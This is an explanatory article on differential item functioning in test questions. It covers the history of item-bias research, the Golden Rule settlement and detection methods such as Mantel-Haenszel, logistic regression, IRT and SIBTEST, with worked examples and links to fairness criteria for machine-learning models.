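# Differential item functioning and its use for finding the sources of unfairness in machine-learning models

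## What differential item functioning is and how it differs from a gap in scores

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups who are equal on the ability the test measures have different chances of giving a particular response. Test developers look for DIF to find questions that may be unfair to groups such as women, ethnic minorities, or people working in a second language. The method grew out of educational and employment testing in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had brought such tests under public scrutiny. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) noted in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that research on fair machine-learning models had no counterpart to DIF, and suggested comparing a model's inputs across groups among people with the same model score.

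An item is a single question or task on a test. The construct is the ability or trait that the developers want the test to measure, such as proficiency in mathematics or knowledge of insurance law. "Ability" here means what a person can do at the time of the test, and does not imply that this level is inborn or fixed. To avoid that implication, Camilli (2006), in the handbook chapter *Test fairness*, prefers "proficiency" for tests of school learning. The focal group is the group whose possible disadvantage the analyst is studying, and the reference group is the group it is compared with. In a study of bias against women, women are the focal group and men are the reference group.

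Now write θ for a person's ability and A for group membership, and let I = 1 stand for a correct answer to the item. The item is free of DIF if, at every level of θ,

P(I = 1 | θ, A = reference) = P(I = 1 | θ, A = focal).

An item has DIF if the two sides differ at one or more levels of θ. The condition for no DIF can be shortened to I ⊥ A | θ, which reads "I is independent of A given θ." This means that if you already know a person's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their answer. For items that allow partial credit, the expected score replaces the chance of a correct answer.

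### Impact, DIF and bias

An item's impact is the difference between groups in the share that gets the item right, before any matching. Impact is not necessarily evidence that something is wrong with the item, though people often treat it that way.

Suppose people have either high or low ability. High-ability people answer an item correctly with probability 0.8 and low-ability people with probability 0.4, whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in their proportions of high- and low-ability people.

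| | Chance of success, both groups | Share of reference group | Share of focal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | 0.8 | 70% | 30% |
| Low ability | 0.4 | 30% | 70% |

The reference group's success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The focal group's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. The item has an impact of 16 percentage points and no DIF.

The 16-point gap is the product of two differences. The groups' shares of high-ability people differ by 0.4, and the chances of success of high- and low-ability people also differ by 0.4, which gives 0.16. So when there is no DIF, the raw gap on an item depends on how far apart the groups are in ability and how sharply the item separates high-ability people from low-ability ones. An item that separates them well will show a gap whenever the groups differ on the construct.

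Comparing overall success rates can also miss differential item functioning. Suppose the groups stay the same, but focal-group members now succeed with probability 0.96 at high ability and 0.56 at low ability. The focal group's overall rate is then 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.68, the same as the reference group's. There is no longer any impact, but the item favours the focal group by 16 percentage points at each level of ability.

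Real tests show milder versions of both patterns. In *Differential Item Functioning*, a course text, Briggs analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On item 26, 30.3% of the female students and 36.2% of the male students answered correctly, a gap of about 6 points, but Briggs found no significant difference between students with similar total scores. On item 12, the raw gap was only 3 points, in favour of the female students, but the matched comparison showed moderate DIF. Selecting the item with the larger raw gap would therefore have missed the one with DIF.

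Total scores can be misleading in the same way. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, includes two data sets that show this. In the first, from a real test of students' understanding of homeostasis, the groups' total scores differ significantly although no item is biased. In the second, which is simulated, two groups have identical distributions of total scores although some items are biased against one of them.

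Calling an item biased, in the sense used from here on, means judging that its DIF comes from something the test should not be measuring. Statistics can more or less establish the DIF, but they cannot determine what belongs to the construct. *Checking Equity* describes an item about childhood illnesses from a biology admission test for medical schools in the Czech Republic, on which women did better than men of equal ability. The experts who reviewed the item attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children, but they kept the item because a doctor has to know about childhood illnesses. A mathematics question that asks for the tip on a restaurant bill is different. A student who is still learning English may know "tip" only as the end of an object, and may miss the question despite being able to work out a percentage. If that happens often enough to produce DIF, few people would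 want to defend the item, since the test is supposed to be about percentages.

The terminology has changed, which makes older papers confusing. Researchers used to call the field "item bias" research. According to Camilli, Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer introduced the term "differential item functioning" (DIF) in 1988 because the word "bias" did not fit many of the items that showed such a difference. Camilli uses "bias" for the purely statistical difference and "unfair" for the judgement that its cause is irrelevant to the construct. More commonly, writers such as Briggs call DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. Both usages distinguish the statistical difference from the judgement about its cause.

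A test can be unfair even if a DIF analysis finds no DIF. Briggs gives the example of groups that had unequal opportunity to learn the material. The test may then measure a real difference in proficiency, with no DIF on any item, and still be an unfair basis for a decision. Camilli adds that an item may offend some test takers without any detectable effect on the statistics.

### From whole tests to single items

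People have worried about unfairness in individual questions for nearly as long as mental tests have existed. Around 1910, Alfred Binet was removing items that seemed to depend too much on a child's home training. But the first quantitative definition of bias in the civil rights era was about whole tests and what they predict.

It came from T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest American test maker. In *Test Bias* (1966), she considered a single line fitted to predict all students' college grades from their admission test scores. She called the test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted that group's grades too low, and biased in its favour if the predictions were consistently too high. Cleary applied this definition to the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), using data on Black and white students at three integrated colleges. The two groups' prediction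 lines did not differ significantly at two colleges in the East. They did differ at a college in the Southwest, where the test overpredicted Black students' grades and so was slightly biased in their favour by her definition. Later studies have mostly found a difference in the same direction. Camilli cites a review of 49 studies in which admission tests overpredicted the first-year grades of African American and Hispanic students by about 0.11 on a four-point scale, and underpredicted women's by 0.05 or 0.06.

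This definition has two problems. First, it needs an outcome to predict, and that outcome has to be sound. If college grades are themselves biased, a fair test can look unfair, or the reverse. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT is also biased, but less so than the grades. Second, the definition judges the test as a whole, so it doesn't show developers which questions to rewrite.

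In *An Investigation of Item Bias* (1966, republished in 1968), Cleary and Hilton looked for bias in individual test items without using an outside criterion. They took twelfth-grade students at integrated high schools who had taken two forms of the Preliminary SAT and divided them by race and by three socioeconomic levels. They defined bias as an interaction between item and group, meaning that the gap between the groups is not the same on every item. Under this approach, a constant gap could be a difference in ability, so an item stands out only when its gap is unusual.

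This was an advance on looking at each raw gap alone, but it does not quite isolate DIF. Suppose the two groups from the example above also answer an easier item, which high-ability people get right with probability 0.95 and low-ability people with probability 0.85. The groups' rates are 92% and 88%, a gap of 4 points, compared with 16 on the first item. This difference in gaps is an interaction between item and group, even though neither item has DIF. The remedy is to compare people of similar ability. In *Item-Race Interaction on a Test of Scholastic Aptitude*, Angoff and Ford (1971) did this with Black and white students in Georgia, matching them on their mathematics scores to study the verbal items and on their verbal scores to study the mathematics items. The interaction between item and race shrank, which showed that some of what had looked like peculiarities of the items had been differences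 between the students.

Scheuneman (1979), in *A Method of Assessing Bias in Test Items*, built matching into the definition by calling an item unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their ethnic group. This is the condition for no DIF given earlier, in the older terminology of item bias. To apply it, Scheuneman used the total score on a set of similar items as the measure of ability, divided that score into a handful of ranges, and compared the groups within each range. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, an early research memo, quotes the definition from a 1975 paper, where the wording originated, and calls it very promising but short of mathematical foundations.

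### The Golden Rule settlement

While psychometricians were moving towards matched comparisons, a lawsuit brought raw gaps back into test construction. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several people who had failed the Illinois licensing examination for insurance agents sued the state's director of insurance and ETS, which wrote the examination. They argued that the test was racially biased and kept Black applicants out of the trade. The parties settled in November 1984, after eight years.

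*Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) describes the terms of the settlement. ETS had to sort the items into two classes. An item went into the preferred class if at least 40% of Black examinees, of white examinees and of all examinees answered it correctly, and if the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS had to build new tests from preferred items and could use the others only when there weren't enough preferred ones. ETS paid no damages and admitted no fault, and its lawyer expected the "overwhelming majority" of the existing items to pass.

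Supporters called this the first objective standard for removing biased items. The lawyer, Stanford von Mayrhauser, replied that inferring bias from a difference in performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap". ETS was right on this point. In the running example, the item without DIF has success rates of 68% and 52%. It meets the 40% minimum, but its 16-point gap exceeds the 15-point limit, so it falls in the class to avoid. Suppose that on another item the reference group's chances of success are 0.65 at high ability and 0.55 at low ability, and the focal group's are 0.55 and 0.45. This item has DIF of 10 points against the focal group at both levels, but it passes because its raw success rates are 62% and 48%, a gap of only 14 points.

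The second item is also a poor measure. High ability raises the chance of success on it by 10 percentage points, compared with 40 on the item that fails. A rule that favors small gaps tends to favor items that barely measure the construct, because an item that measures ability well turns any difference in ability into a visible gap. Consistent with this, *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to SAT items and found that it was ineffective at detecting biased items and could damage the test's reliability and validity.

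But the plaintiffs had a better argument than the one about detecting bias, and it didn't require showing that any question was biased. Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped to design the settlement, asked why anyone would use a question with a large racial difference when an equally hard question on the same content had a small one. In *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) pointed out that methods for finding biased items judge each item against the rest of the test, so they cannot show that the test as a whole is unbiased. They also argued that ordinary test construction can make bias worse. Suppose that 80 items measure only the construct and 20 also measure something that favours one group. Developers prefer items that correlate strongly with the total score. The 20 biased items would correlate best, because only they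 measure both of the things that contribute to the total, so developers would keep them for the next edition.

Their point about the limits of item-level methods is sound and serious, but it does not make the raw gap a measure of bias. The answer to Shapiro's question depends on what "equally hard" means. If two items have the same chance of success at every ability level in the reference group, any difference between their raw gaps must come from the focal group's results at a given ability, which is DIF, and choosing the item with the smaller gap is sensible. But two items can be equally hard on average and differ greatly in how well they separate high ability from low. The settlement matched items on content and set a minimum success rate, but it did not match them on how well they separate ability levels.

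### Fairness terms for models

Hutchinson and Mitchell show that the terms used in machine learning correspond closely to those used in testing. A model takes in features, each written Xᵢ, which are the facts it uses about a person, such as income or length of credit history. From these it computes a score R, such as an estimated chance that the person will repay a loan. The decision D, such as whether to lend, usually depends on whether the score passes a cut-off. The recorded outcome Y is what later appears in the data, such as whether the person repaid. Hutchinson and Mitchell call Y the ground truth, but "recorded outcome" is safer because records can be wrong. Features correspond to test items, a person's feature values to their answers, and the model's score to the test score.

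Three criteria recur, with A again standing for group:

- Independence requires the score to have the same distribution in every group: R ⊥ A.
- Separation, also known as equalized odds, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same recorded outcome: R ⊥ A | Y.
- Sufficiency requires the recorded outcome to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same score: Y ⊥ A | R.

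Each can also apply to the decision, with D in place of R. No model can satisfy more than one of them except in special cases, such as when groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly. Cleary's definition of test bias belongs with sufficiency because both compare groups' outcomes at the same score. The two coincide when Cleary's condition holds for every group and the score and outcome are jointly normal.

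The condition for no DIF, I ⊥ A | θ, has the form of separation, with one item in place of the score R and ability in place of the recorded outcome Y. Nobody observes ability, so test developers usually use the total score instead, as Scheuneman did. The total score then corresponds to both R, because it is the test's output, and Y, because it is the best available evidence of a person's ability. In a lending model, R and Y are separate quantities, so an analyst who wants to match people before comparing their features has to choose between them.

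## How matched groups are compared on one item

After matching people on the total score, test developers compare the groups on one item at each score and combine those comparisons into a single result. The methods differ mainly in how they combine the comparisons, and some cannot detect a difference that changes direction as ability rises. The matching score measures ability with some error, which causes problems of its own, but for now we treat it as accurate.

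### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the most common method in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer adapted it to test items in the 1980s. The analyst needs to know each test taker's group and total score, and whether they got the item right. The analyst puts people with the same score, or with scores in a narrow range, into one stratum and counts each group's right and wrong answers within that stratum.

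Suppose there are only two strata, each with 100 people from each group.

| Stratum | Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | Reference | 40 | 60 |
| Low scores | Focal | 30 | 70 |
| High scores | Reference | 80 | 20 |
| High scores | Focal | 70 | 30 |

The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the low stratum the odds are 40/60 for the reference group and 30/70 for the focal group, so the ratio between them is (40 × 70)/(60 × 30), or 1.56. In the high stratum it is (80 × 30)/(20 × 70), or 1.71. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure treats these as two estimates of one common odds ratio and pools them. Write r₁ and r₀ for the reference group's right and wrong answers in a stratum, f₁ and f₀ for the focal group's, and n for the number of people in the stratum. Then

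common odds ratio = Σ(r₁f₀/n) / Σ(r₀f₁/n),

where Σ means adding up over the strata. Both strata here have 200 people, so n cancels and the ratio is (2800 + 2400)/(1800 + 1400) = 5200/3200 = 1.625. Among people with similar scores, the reference group's odds of getting the item right are about 1.6 times the focal group's.

The next step is a chi-square test of whether chance could easily have produced this ratio. In the low stratum, 70 of the 200 people answered correctly. Half of the stratum belongs to the reference group, so if group made no difference you would expect about 35 of those correct answers to come from it. In the high stratum you would expect 75. That makes 110 in all, and the reference group actually gave 120. The test statistic is

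χ² = (|Σr₁ − ΣE| − ½)² / ΣV,

where E is the expected count in a stratum and V is its variance. To get V, multiply the stratum's four totals (reference, focal, right and wrong) and divide by n²(n − 1). The variances are 11.4 and 9.4, so χ² is 9.5²/20.85, or about 4.3. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

The ½ in the formula is an optional continuity correction, used because counts move in whole numbers. *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) omits it because it distorts the rate of false alarms. Without it, χ² would be 4.8. People with perfect or zero scores contribute nothing to the calculation, according to the *difmh* manual page for the statistics program Stata. At either score, everyone has the same result on the item, so the groups can't differ.

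ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio).

Because of the logarithm, DIF of the same size in opposite directions gives deltas that differ only in sign. Odds ratios of 2 and ½, for instance, become deltas of −1.6 and +1.6. A negative delta means the item is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. In the example, delta is −2.35 × 0.486, or −1.14.

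ETS sorts items into three categories by the absolute value of delta. According to Briggs, category A covers values below 1 and means negligible DIF. Category B covers values from 1 to 1.5 and means moderate DIF, and developers can use these items with caution. Category C covers values above 1.5, and developers should not use these items unless content experts can justify them. Under the full ETS rule, an item also goes into A if its delta is not significantly different from zero, and it goes into C only if the absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The example item has a delta of −1.14 and a significant chi-square, so it falls in B.

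If focal-group members at a given score get an item right half the time, matched reference-group members would get it right about 60% of the time if the item's delta is at the −1 boundary, and about 65% of the time if it is at the −1.5 boundary.

The B rating is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the example's odds ratio, calculated with the formula in Stata's manual, runs from about 1.05 to 2.51. On the delta scale this is −0.12 to −2.16, which includes values in all three categories. So with 400 people, the analyst can be fairly confident that the item favours the reference group, but has little idea by how much.

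The odds ratio used here has the reference group's odds in the numerator, so a ratio above 1 favours that group. In Stata's manual, a ratio above 1 favours the focal group. Anyone comparing results from different programs needs to check which convention each one uses.

### Differences in percentage points

Most people who review flagged items find odds ratios hard to interpret. Neil Dorans and Edward Kulick, also at ETS, developed a standardization index that expresses DIF as a difference in success rates. For each stratum, the analyst subtracts the reference group's success rate from the focal group's. The index is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of focal-group members in each stratum.

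In the example the difference is −0.10 in both strata, so the index is −0.10. This means that 100 of the 200 focal-group members answered correctly, whereas 120 would have done so if they had succeeded at the same rates as reference-group members with similar scores. By the usual convention, values within 0.05 of zero are negligible and values beyond 0.10 in either direction warrant careful examination. This item is exactly at the 0.10 threshold.

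The index and the odds ratio can suggest different amounts of DIF, especially on very easy or very hard items. Suppose focal-group members at every score get an easy item right 95% of the time, and the odds ratio is again 1.625. Matched reference-group members would then get it right about 97% of the time. Delta is still −1.14, which is moderate DIF, but the standardization index is only −0.02. I think both numbers are valid, since delta measures how far group membership shifts the odds of a correct answer and the index measures how many answers it changes.

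### Crossing curves and logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure pools the strata on the assumption that the odds ratio is the same in all of them. DIF is uniform if its size in log-odds is the same at every ability level, and nonuniform if its size or direction changes with ability. The DIF in the example is close to uniform, with odds ratios of 1.56 and 1.71. The most troublesome case of nonuniform DIF is an item that favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability.

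Briggs plots such a pair of curves. The log-odds of success are 1.5θ in the reference group and 0.6θ in the focal group, where θ is ability in standard deviations from the average. These give the following chances of success.

| Ability | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 18% | 35% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above average | 82% | 65% |

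With 100 people from each group at each level, the odds ratio is 0.41 in the lower stratum and 2.45 in the upper. The Mantel-Haenszel pooled odds ratio is (18 × 65 + 82 × 35)/(82 × 35 + 18 × 65), which is exactly 1. Delta and the standardization index are both zero, although the matched groups differ by 17 percentage points in each stratum.

Real groups are seldom spread so evenly, so the cancellation is usually only partial. If the lower stratum had 300 focal-group members instead of 100, the common odds ratio would be 0.84 and delta about +0.4. The item would still be in category A, but it would now appear to slightly favour the focal group. That could be seriously misleading if the test were used to select people of high ability, because the item puts high-ability members of the focal group at a disadvantage.

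Logistic regression can separate the two kinds of DIF. Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed it for this purpose in 1990. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, who later apply the same test to algorithms' decisions, write the model in this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG.

Let G be 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The coefficient β₂ shifts the focal group's log-odds by the same amount at every ability level, and β₃ changes how steeply they rise with ability. If both are zero, the item has no DIF. If only β₂ is nonzero, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ is nonzero, the DIF is nonuniform, whatever the value of β₂. For the crossing curves above, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −0.9, so the groups differ only through the β₃ term, which Mantel-Haenszel lacks.

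In practice, the analyst uses the total score in place of θ and fits three models: one with ability alone, one that adds group, and one that also adds their product. If adding group improves the fit by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, that is evidence of nonuniform DIF. Briggs does this for item 20 of the mathematics test described earlier, an item that 16% of the female students and 28% of the male students answered correctly. Adding gender improved the fit by 18.5 on the chi-square scale, well above the 3.84 threshold, while adding the product improved it by only 0.002. The male students' advantage on this item was therefore about the same, in log-odds, at every total score.

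In simulations for *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, Rogers and Swaminathan (1993) found that logistic regression with the extra term was more powerful than Mantel-Haenszel for nonuniform DIF and equally powerful for uniform DIF. However, its test statistic did not follow the expected distribution on items that were very difficult and separated ability levels sharply. Analysts who prefer to keep Mantel-Haenszel can add a second test for a trend in the odds ratios across strata. In *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, Penfield (2003) found that the combination had good power and an acceptable rate of false alarms in a variety of conditions.

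### Item response curves

Item response theory (IRT) describes each item by a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. The analyst estimates the curves and people's abilities together from the whole set of answers. The three-parameter version of the curve is

P(correct | θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty, b, moves the curve left or right, and the discrimination, a, sets how steeply it rises. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance of success for people of very low ability, often around 0.2 or 0.25 on a multiple-choice item. At θ = b, the chance of success is halfway between c and 1. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. If all items also have the same discrimination, the result is the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty.

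An item has DIF if the two groups need different curves. When there is no guessing, a difference in difficulty alone gives uniform DIF, and a difference in discrimination gives nonuniform DIF. Stata's introductory manual page *DIF* gives an example of uniform DIF in which people of average ability have a 73% chance of success in the reference group and a 50% chance in the focal group. That is a gap of about 1 in log-odds, or a delta of about −2.3, well inside category C.

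Estimating the curves separately for each group creates a problem, because ability has no natural zero. Programs usually set the average ability in each dataset to zero. In Briggs's example, the second group's true average is 0.5 units higher than the first group's. Setting both averages to zero makes every item appear 0.5 units harder for the first group, even if no item has DIF. Analysts therefore need anchor items, which they assume are free of DIF, to put both groups on a common scale.

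Once both groups' estimates are on the same scale, Frederic Lord's chi-square test compares the item's estimated parameters between the groups. For difficulty alone, the statistic is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors. If the estimates are 0.0 and 0.4, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15, the statistic is 0.16/0.0369, or 4.3, which is just significant at the 5% level. The full test compares difficulty and discrimination together and accounts for the correlation between their estimation errors.

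Curves with different parameters can still be close together, at least over the range of ability where most people are. Nambury Raju's measures compare the curves directly by calculating the area between them. The signed area lets differences in opposite directions cancel, and the unsigned area counts them all as positive. If the groups share the same discrimination and there is no guessing, both areas equal the difference in difficulty. Briggs's example of uniform DIF has difficulties of 0 and 0.8, so its area is 0.8. His crossing curves have a signed area of zero and an unsigned area of about 1.39, so by the unsigned measure they are further apart than the uniform pair.

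The area's drawback is that it gives gaps at rare ability levels as much weight as gaps in the middle of the distribution. If the guessing parameters differ, the curves do not converge at the low end and the total area is infinite, so the analyst has to limit the ability range.

Another IRT method, the likelihood-ratio test, fits the model once with the same curve for both groups and once with separate curves for the item under study, then tests whether the second fit is significantly better. This test is more flexible than Mantel-Haenszel but not always more powerful. In simulations reported in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014), Mantel-Haenszel had more power to detect uniform DIF, the constant difference it is designed for.

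### SIBTEST

Robin Shealy and William Stout's simultaneous item bias test, or SIBTEST, compares people with the same score without fitting a curve. The analyst divides the test into the studied item and a matching subtest of items believed to measure only the construct. At each subtest score, the analyst finds the difference between the groups' average results on the studied item, after adjusting for measurement error in the subtest score. The weighted average of these differences estimates DIF, and dividing it by its standard error gives the test statistic.

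SIBTEST can also examine several items at once. Five questions about the same reading passage may each have DIF too small to detect, but if they all favour the same group, their combined DIF may be large enough to detect. This is useful when the suspected cause is something the questions share, such as the topic of the passage.

The basic estimate is an average of signed differences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. A later version, Crossing SIBTEST, estimates the point where the differences change direction and reverses their sign on one side of it.

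*Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (Narayanan and Swaminathan, 1996) compared the simultaneous item bias procedure, logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel under 384 simulated conditions. The first two were equally good at detecting nonuniform DIF in most conditions, while Mantel-Haenszel did poorly on items whose curves crossed. But only Mantel-Haenszel kept its false alarms within the expected limits. An analyst with no reason to expect crossing curves can reasonably start with Mantel-Haenszel, as long as they don't take a clean result as proof that the curves don't cross.

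### Sample size, repeated tests and effect size

Significance depends heavily on the number of people. If the first example had 200 people instead of 400, with the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 1.625, but the chi-square would fall from 4.3 to 1.9, which is not significant, and the item would move from category B to A. With 4,000 people, the chi-square would be about 48, which is stronger evidence of DIF, but the item would stay in B because the DIF would be no larger.

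Real DIF can go unnoticed in small samples. *DIF detection*, a note on a 1989 comparison by Schulz and colleagues, describes DIF between men and women that Mantel-Haenszel detected with 1,000 people in each group but missed when the researchers randomly cut the groups to 100. A Rasch-based method still found it. *DIF*, a help page for the Rasch program Winsteps, cites a study of items with four response categories. In that study, 200 people per group were enough to detect moderate uniform DIF, except on a two-item scale, which needed 300. Nonuniform DIF required considerably more. These figures are rough guides, since the number needed also depends on the method, the length of the test and the size of DIF the developer cares about.

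Large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become significant. In the Stata manual's analysis of nine mathematics and science items answered by 1,500 students, four items showed significant DIF between male and female students. When the odds ratios are converted to deltas, only one of the four reaches 1 in absolute size, at about 1.1. In Briggs's 31-item analysis, eight items were significant, but five of those were in category A. Test developers therefore use a significance test to avoid mistaking chance for DIF, and also look at the effect size to judge whether the DIF is big enough to worry about.

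Combining the two criteria can make a rule too strict. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses items even when samples are large. One reason is that if an item's true delta is exactly 1.5, about half of all samples will give an estimate below 1.5, however large the samples are. Zwick concluded that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules, and that better rules for combining data from several administrations of a test would allow DIF analysis in more situations.

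Testing many items also produces false alarms. If none of Briggs's 31 items had DIF, testing each at the 5% level would still flag one or two on average. The ACT report *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 31 items, each must be significant at 0.05/31, or 0.0016. Only items 20 and 21 in Briggs's analysis meet this threshold, and item 12, the third item with moderate DIF, does not. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, instead of the chance of having any at all. On the same results, it flags items 12, 20, 21 and 27. There is a good case for the less strict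 method when a flag only leads to a review, because a false alarm wastes some of the reviewers' time, while a missed biased item may harm everyone in the focal group who takes the test.

### Searching for the groups

With all these methods, the analyst must choose the groups in advance, which is awkward for a variable such as age. Splitting people at the median age can hide DIF that affects only the very old, and testing for DIF by sex and by age separately can miss an item that is unusually easy for men over 40.

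A Rasch tree searches for the groups to compare, using a procedure that Strobl, Schneider and colleagues describe in *Using the raschtree function for detecting differential item functioning*. The program first fits one Rasch model to everybody, then tests whether the item difficulties change with any of the background variables the analyst supplies. If they do, it splits the sample on that variable, at the value where the difficulties change most, and fits a separate model to each part. It repeats this within each part until it finds no significant change or the groups become too small.

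One example uses 1,075 people who took a 45-question general knowledge quiz on the website of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2009. The tree could split people by gender, age, semester of study, elite student status, and how often they visited the website. It split first on gender, then divided the women by whether they visited more than once a week and the men by whether they visited more than two or three times a week. An analyst who compared only men and women would have missed the differences between frequent and occasional visitors.

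A search like this can pick up chance patterns in the sample, so Strobl and colleagues refitted the tree to 50 random subsamples, each containing about 63% of the people. Gender appeared in all 50 trees, frequency of visits in 60%, and no other variable in more than 18%. Strobl and colleagues describe both effects as quite stable, which is clearly right for gender. The evidence for frequency of visits is weaker, although the smaller subsamples would have made any effect harder to find.

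A split shows that the difficulties of some items differ between the groups. To find out which items, the analyst has to compare the difficulties on each side of the split. A tree with no splits does not prove that the test has no DIF, because the search relies on significance tests and can miss DIF in a small sample.

### Overlapping groups

Intersectional DIF analysis also looks beyond single variables, by comparing groups defined by combinations of them, such as low-income Black test takers and high-income white ones. An and Kim cite several studies in which it flagged more items than separate analyses of race, gender or income. The number of comparisons grows quickly. With two income groups and three racial groups, there are 4 comparisons between the original groups and 15 between their combinations. Making all 19 on each of 20 items would take 380 tests, of which about 19 would be significant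 at the 5% level by chance alone.

The statistical tests also draw on overlapping groups of people. If most high-income test takers are white, comparisons by income and by race include many of the same people, and their results tend to agree. An and Kim show that this causes two different problems.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the tests largely repeat each other. If three tests at the 5% level are independent and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Dividing the significance level by three brings this back to about 5%. But if the tests largely repeat each other, the chance is already lower than 14%, and dividing by three takes it below 5%. The correction still protects against false alarms, but it makes real DIF harder to detect than it needs to be.

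An and Kim's remedy is a parametric bootstrap, which uses simulated data to work out how the tests behave together. They fit a model without DIF to the real data, then use that model to generate new answers to the item under study, keeping each person's group and their answers to all the other items. They run the same tests on the new data, record the smallest p-value, and repeat the simulation many times. An observed p-value counts as significant if fewer than 5% of the recorded p-values are smaller. In simulated exams with 1,000 people and 20 items, this kept the chance of any false alarm across three comparisons close to 5%, however much the groups overlapped. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance was below 5%, and it fell further as the high-income group became more heavily white. The simulation covered three comparisons on a single item, so a developer who tests all the items would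 still have to correct for the additional tests.

The other problem is that DIF on one variable can look like DIF on another, which An and Kim call signal interference. They simulated an item that favoured high-income people by 0.3 in log-odds and had no race effect. Tests comparing Black and white people flagged the item more often when income and race overlapped strongly. The item appeared to favour white people when most high-income people were white, and Black people when most were Black. Even a small effect can interfere in this way, since the built-in DIF was only about 0.7 on the delta scale, which would be category A.

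They adjusted for this by including the estimated income effect in the simulated data, so that a difference between races was significant only if it was larger than income alone would produce. False alarms returned to about 5%. But the analyst has to decide beforehand that income is the source. If the analyst chooses income because its test was significant, the estimate of its effect will tend to be too large, making the adjustment too severe. If race and income both cause DIF, the income estimate will absorb part of the effect of race, and the test for race will lose power. An and Kim suspect that in many published studies that reported DIF by both race and income, one of the two would no longer be significant after controlling for the other.

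## Matching on ability when ability is estimated from the same test

The matching score is an estimate of ability built from the same items that are being checked for unfairness, so unfair items affect which people are matched as equally able, and the matching then affects which items look unfair. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, notes that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure implicitly assumes that every item except the one under study is free of DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in the review *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, compare this to the assumption behind anchor items, since the matching score serves as the anchor.

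### Measurement error

A test score contains error even when every item is fair, and this error matters when the groups differ in average ability. Suppose the reference group averages 60 on a test and the focal group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If one person from each group scores 60, the reference-group member is at their group's average and the focal-group member is one standard deviation above theirs. People who score that far above their group's average have had good luck more often than bad, so the focal-group member's true score is probably the lower of the two.

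Kelley's formula gives the size of the difference. Write a person's observed score as X = T + e. Here T is the true score, meaning the average the person would get over many equivalent tests, and e is an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with T. The test's reliability, ρ, is Var(T)/Var(X), the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Within a group, the line that best predicts T from X has slope Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Because the error is uncorrelated with T, Cov(T, X) equals Var(T), and the slope is ρ. The line passes through the group's mean, μ_g, which is the same for true and observed scores. If the relationship is linear, then

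E[T | X = x, group g] = μ_g + ρ(x − μ_g) = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ_g.

So the best estimate of a person's true score lies between their own score and their group's mean. If reliability is the same in both groups, people with the same observed score differ in expected true score by

(1 − ρ)(μ_reference − μ_focal).

Suppose the test's reliability is 0.8 and the mean score is 60 in the reference group and 50 in the focal group, a difference of one standard deviation. If one member of each group scores 60, the reference-group member has an expected true score of 60, and the focal-group member has one of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. Matching on the test score therefore reduces the difference in expected true scores from one standard deviation to 0.2.

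This remaining difference can look like DIF. If the log-odds of success on an item rise by 1.5 for each standard deviation of ability, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations produces a false delta of up to about −0.7. That is in category A, but with a reliability of 0.6 the difference in ability doubles and the item moves into category B. The error is largest for short tests and for groups that are far apart in ability.

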